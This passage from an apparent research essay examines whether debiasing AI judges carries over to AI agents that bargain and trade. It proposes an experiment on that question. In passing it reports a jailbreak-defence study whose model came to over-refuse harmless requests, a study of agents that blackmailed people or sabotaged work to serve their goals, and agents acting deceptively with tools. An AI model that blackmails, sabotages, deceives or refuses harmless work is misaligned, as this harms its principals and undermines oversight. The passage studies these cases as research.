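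Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. Their training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. An AI buyer might likewise learn to disregard a seller's identity even when its principal has asked it to deal only with licensed human brokers.

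### From answering questions to acting

Research on racial and gender bias has repeatedly found that models that behave well in a simple test may not behave well in a realistic one. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared models' answers to direct questions about social groups with the choices agents made while playing members of those groups, such as whether to evacuate before a flood. Newer models showed less bias when asked directly but larger differences between groups in the role-play. This is weak evidence about trade because the models wrote the characters they played. The differences show how a model portrays a group, which may not be how it treats someone from that group.

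Hiring is a closer parallel. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models anti-discrimination instructions that had worked well in earlier tests with bare résumés. When they added ordinary details, such as a company's name, its culture, or a rule to interview only the top 10% of candidates, the models favored Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The bias did not appear in the models' written reasoning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also reports that even the best debiasing prompts did not consistently stop a model's existing biases from carrying over into prompted tasks.

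Karvonen and Marks had more success with an edit to the models' activations. From a simple synthetic dataset, they found a direction $u$ that separates two groups, such as male and female candidates, and the midpoint $b$ between the groups along it. While the model was reading a résumé, they replaced each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a - (\langle a, u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

which places every candidate at the midpoint. Bias fell below 2.5% in every realistic setting, and the edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college affiliation. Because the simple and realistic tests apparently drew on the same internal representation, a remedy built from the first could work in the second. A researcher could look for a direction that separates AI-labeled from human-labeled sellers in simple comparisons and apply the edit during a negotiation. Whether it would also reduce a preference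 for machine prose is unknown.

Training on text can change how a model handles money. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about people who use AI chatbots. In one set, the users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The copies then played a trust game in which they could send a partner up to \$10, and the amount sent was tripled. When the partner was a chatbot user with a record of ten fair exchanges, the copy trained on helpful users sent about \$8.60 and the copy trained on exploitative users sent \$3.70.

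Both copies expected to get back about \$15 if they sent everything, yet one sent less than half as much as the other. Comparing only their predictions would have shown no difference between them. A judge's verdict is also a stated opinion, and correcting it may not change how the agent spends money.

The effect of this training lasted over many turns. In a simulation, groups of five agents shared a limited resource for up to 12 months. When one agent in each group had been trained on exploitative users, all 15 groups exhausted the resource early. When that agent had been trained on helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted. These results show that training on text can carry over to trade, but they don't establish that debiasing would, because the experiments taught models a belief about people and did not try to remove a bias.

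Developers have also tested whether safety training on conversations improves agents that use tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that blackmailed people or sabotaged work when this served their goals. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios, all with acceptable behavior, lowered the rate of this misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the values behind the behavior, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude only advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well on this test and better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

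Other results range from no transfer to broad transfer. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on 230,000 documents, mostly fictional, about AI systems that behave well. The training had a clear effect on questions similar to the documents, but on agent tasks the model did no better than one trained on stories of AI misbehavior. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for good conduct in realistic conversations, with fairness as one of 15 target traits. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. It also became less deceptive when using tools, which the added training had not covered. Anthropic reports that training on simple one-turn conversations can improve agents' behavior if the model has first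 been trained on a written specification of its values.

None of these projects measured favoritism toward AIs, but they suggest that a judge's training data may lack reasons, since a verdict of "1" or "2" contains none. Training a judge to explain that authorship doesn't affect what a product is worth might carry over better to negotiation and trading, particularly if the examples also include advice to shoppers and disputes between buyers and sellers.

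Later training can also weaken a correction for bias. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that imitating example negotiations made bargaining agents selective about which deals to accept, but reinforcement learning afterward pushed them toward closing deals. A developer who corrects a model's judgments and then trains it to bargain should therefore test for bias again after the bargaining training.

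### What counts as the right behavior

Training requires correct answers, but people disagree about what these are in a market. Some think an agent should treat AI and human counterparts equally, some think it should give humans priority, and others think it should do whatever is best for its principal. These views can require different labels for the same example.

| Situation | Equal treatment | Priority for humans | Loyalty to the principal |
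|---|---|---|---|
| The AI offer is \$2 better | Choose the AI offer | Choose the human offer, if the priority is worth more than \$2 | Choose the AI offer |
| The offers are identical, but AI sellers as a group deliver late more often | Ignore the group's record | Choose the human offer | Choose the human offer |
| A human seller would accept a lower price than an AI seller would | Offer both the same price | Don't press the human for the lower price | Pay each as little as it will accept |

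The best argument for equal treatment is that an AI seller usually acts for a person or company, so rejecting its better offer harms them as well as the buyer. The rule is also easy to check, because swapping the labels should not change the outcome. People seem to hold agents to similar standards in at least one respect. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants considered an even split of ten units the most appropriate offer whether or not a language model was acting for someone. But equal treatment can require an agent to ignore information that its principal would want it to use.

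Supporters of human priority can argue that mistakenly favoring AI sellers does more harm than mistakenly favoring humans. If many buyers slightly favor AI sellers, people who can't afford an AI agent may lose their livelihoods, while a slight preference for humans mostly costs companies some sales. Favoring humans can also cost the principal little. In the model above, a human bonus of \$3 costs an average of 11 cents per purchase. However, the human seller may represent a large company and the AI a poor shopkeeper. A bonus for the word "human" would also encourage sellers to lie about who they are.

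The argument for an agent's loyalty to its principal is that the principal is paying. An agent that gives up \$3 to favor humans is giving away the principal's money, and so is one that overpays AIs. But a perfectly loyal agent would exploit any counterpart that bargains badly, and those counterparts will often be people without an agent of their own.

A developer doesn't have to settle the whole dispute in training. Equal treatment is a reasonable default because the principal can still ask for something else, such as buying from local craftspeople when the price difference is less than \$5. A preference built into the weights would be harder for the principal to see or change. Equal treatment only works as a default if the agent can still follow such instructions after training.

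Training past the target does harm, whichever target a developer chooses. If one-sided training moved $B$ from \$10 to −\$5, the agent would choose the AI offer only 37.5% of the time and lose 31 cents per purchase, exactly as much as an agent with a remaining bias of \$5 toward AIs. The judges that Zhou and colleagues trained may have overshot in the same way. Trade offers a better check than most judging tasks because the experimenter can set the products' values and calculate the correct choice without gold judges.

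### An experiment on transfer

A direct test would have the same model judge offers and bargain over them, both before and after training. To separate the two biases, the experiment would need to vary both the actual author of the seller's messages and the author named on the label.

1. Create bargaining games in which the experimenter knows what the product is worth to the buyer. Sellers lower their prices by a fixed rule, so that bargaining skill can't affect the result.
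2. Have people and models write the sellers' messages for the same sequence of prices. Show each set of messages with a human label, an AI label or no label, regardless of the true author.
3. Run each game without stakes, with the model recommending a fair price to a stranger, and with stakes, with the model spending its principal's money.
4. Train one copy of the model on unlabeled comparisons of human and machine text, another on the same comparisons with swapped labels, and a control copy on ordinary comparisons in which authorship plays no role. Repeat all the games with each copy.

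Two authors (human and model), three label conditions and two levels of stakes make 12 conditions for each copy. The outcome is the principal's surplus. The label effect is the bargaining measure $F$, here the average surplus under a human label minus the average under an AI label. The prose effect is the average surplus with a human author minus the average with a model author when there is no label. A treatment works if it brings these effects closer to zero than they are in the control copy. If the trained copies were compared only with the original model, a general improvement in bargaining could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

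The experiment would not need to be very large. To detect a difference of $\delta$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of games to play under both labels is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the surplus and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two runs of the same game. If $\sigma$ is \$10 and $\rho$ is 0.8, about 314 games are enough to detect a label effect of \$1. Comparing a trained copy with the control takes about twice as many games for each.

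If training on unlabeled text shrank the prose effect and left the label effect unchanged, the two biases would need to be treated separately, as in the numerical example. If swapped labels removed the label effect only when nothing was at stake, tests on judging tasks would poorly predict how an agent spends money. The experimenter should also vary the principal's instructions, for instance between "get the lowest price" and "reach a fair deal", because the wording of the agent's role had a large effect on Opus in the computing game.
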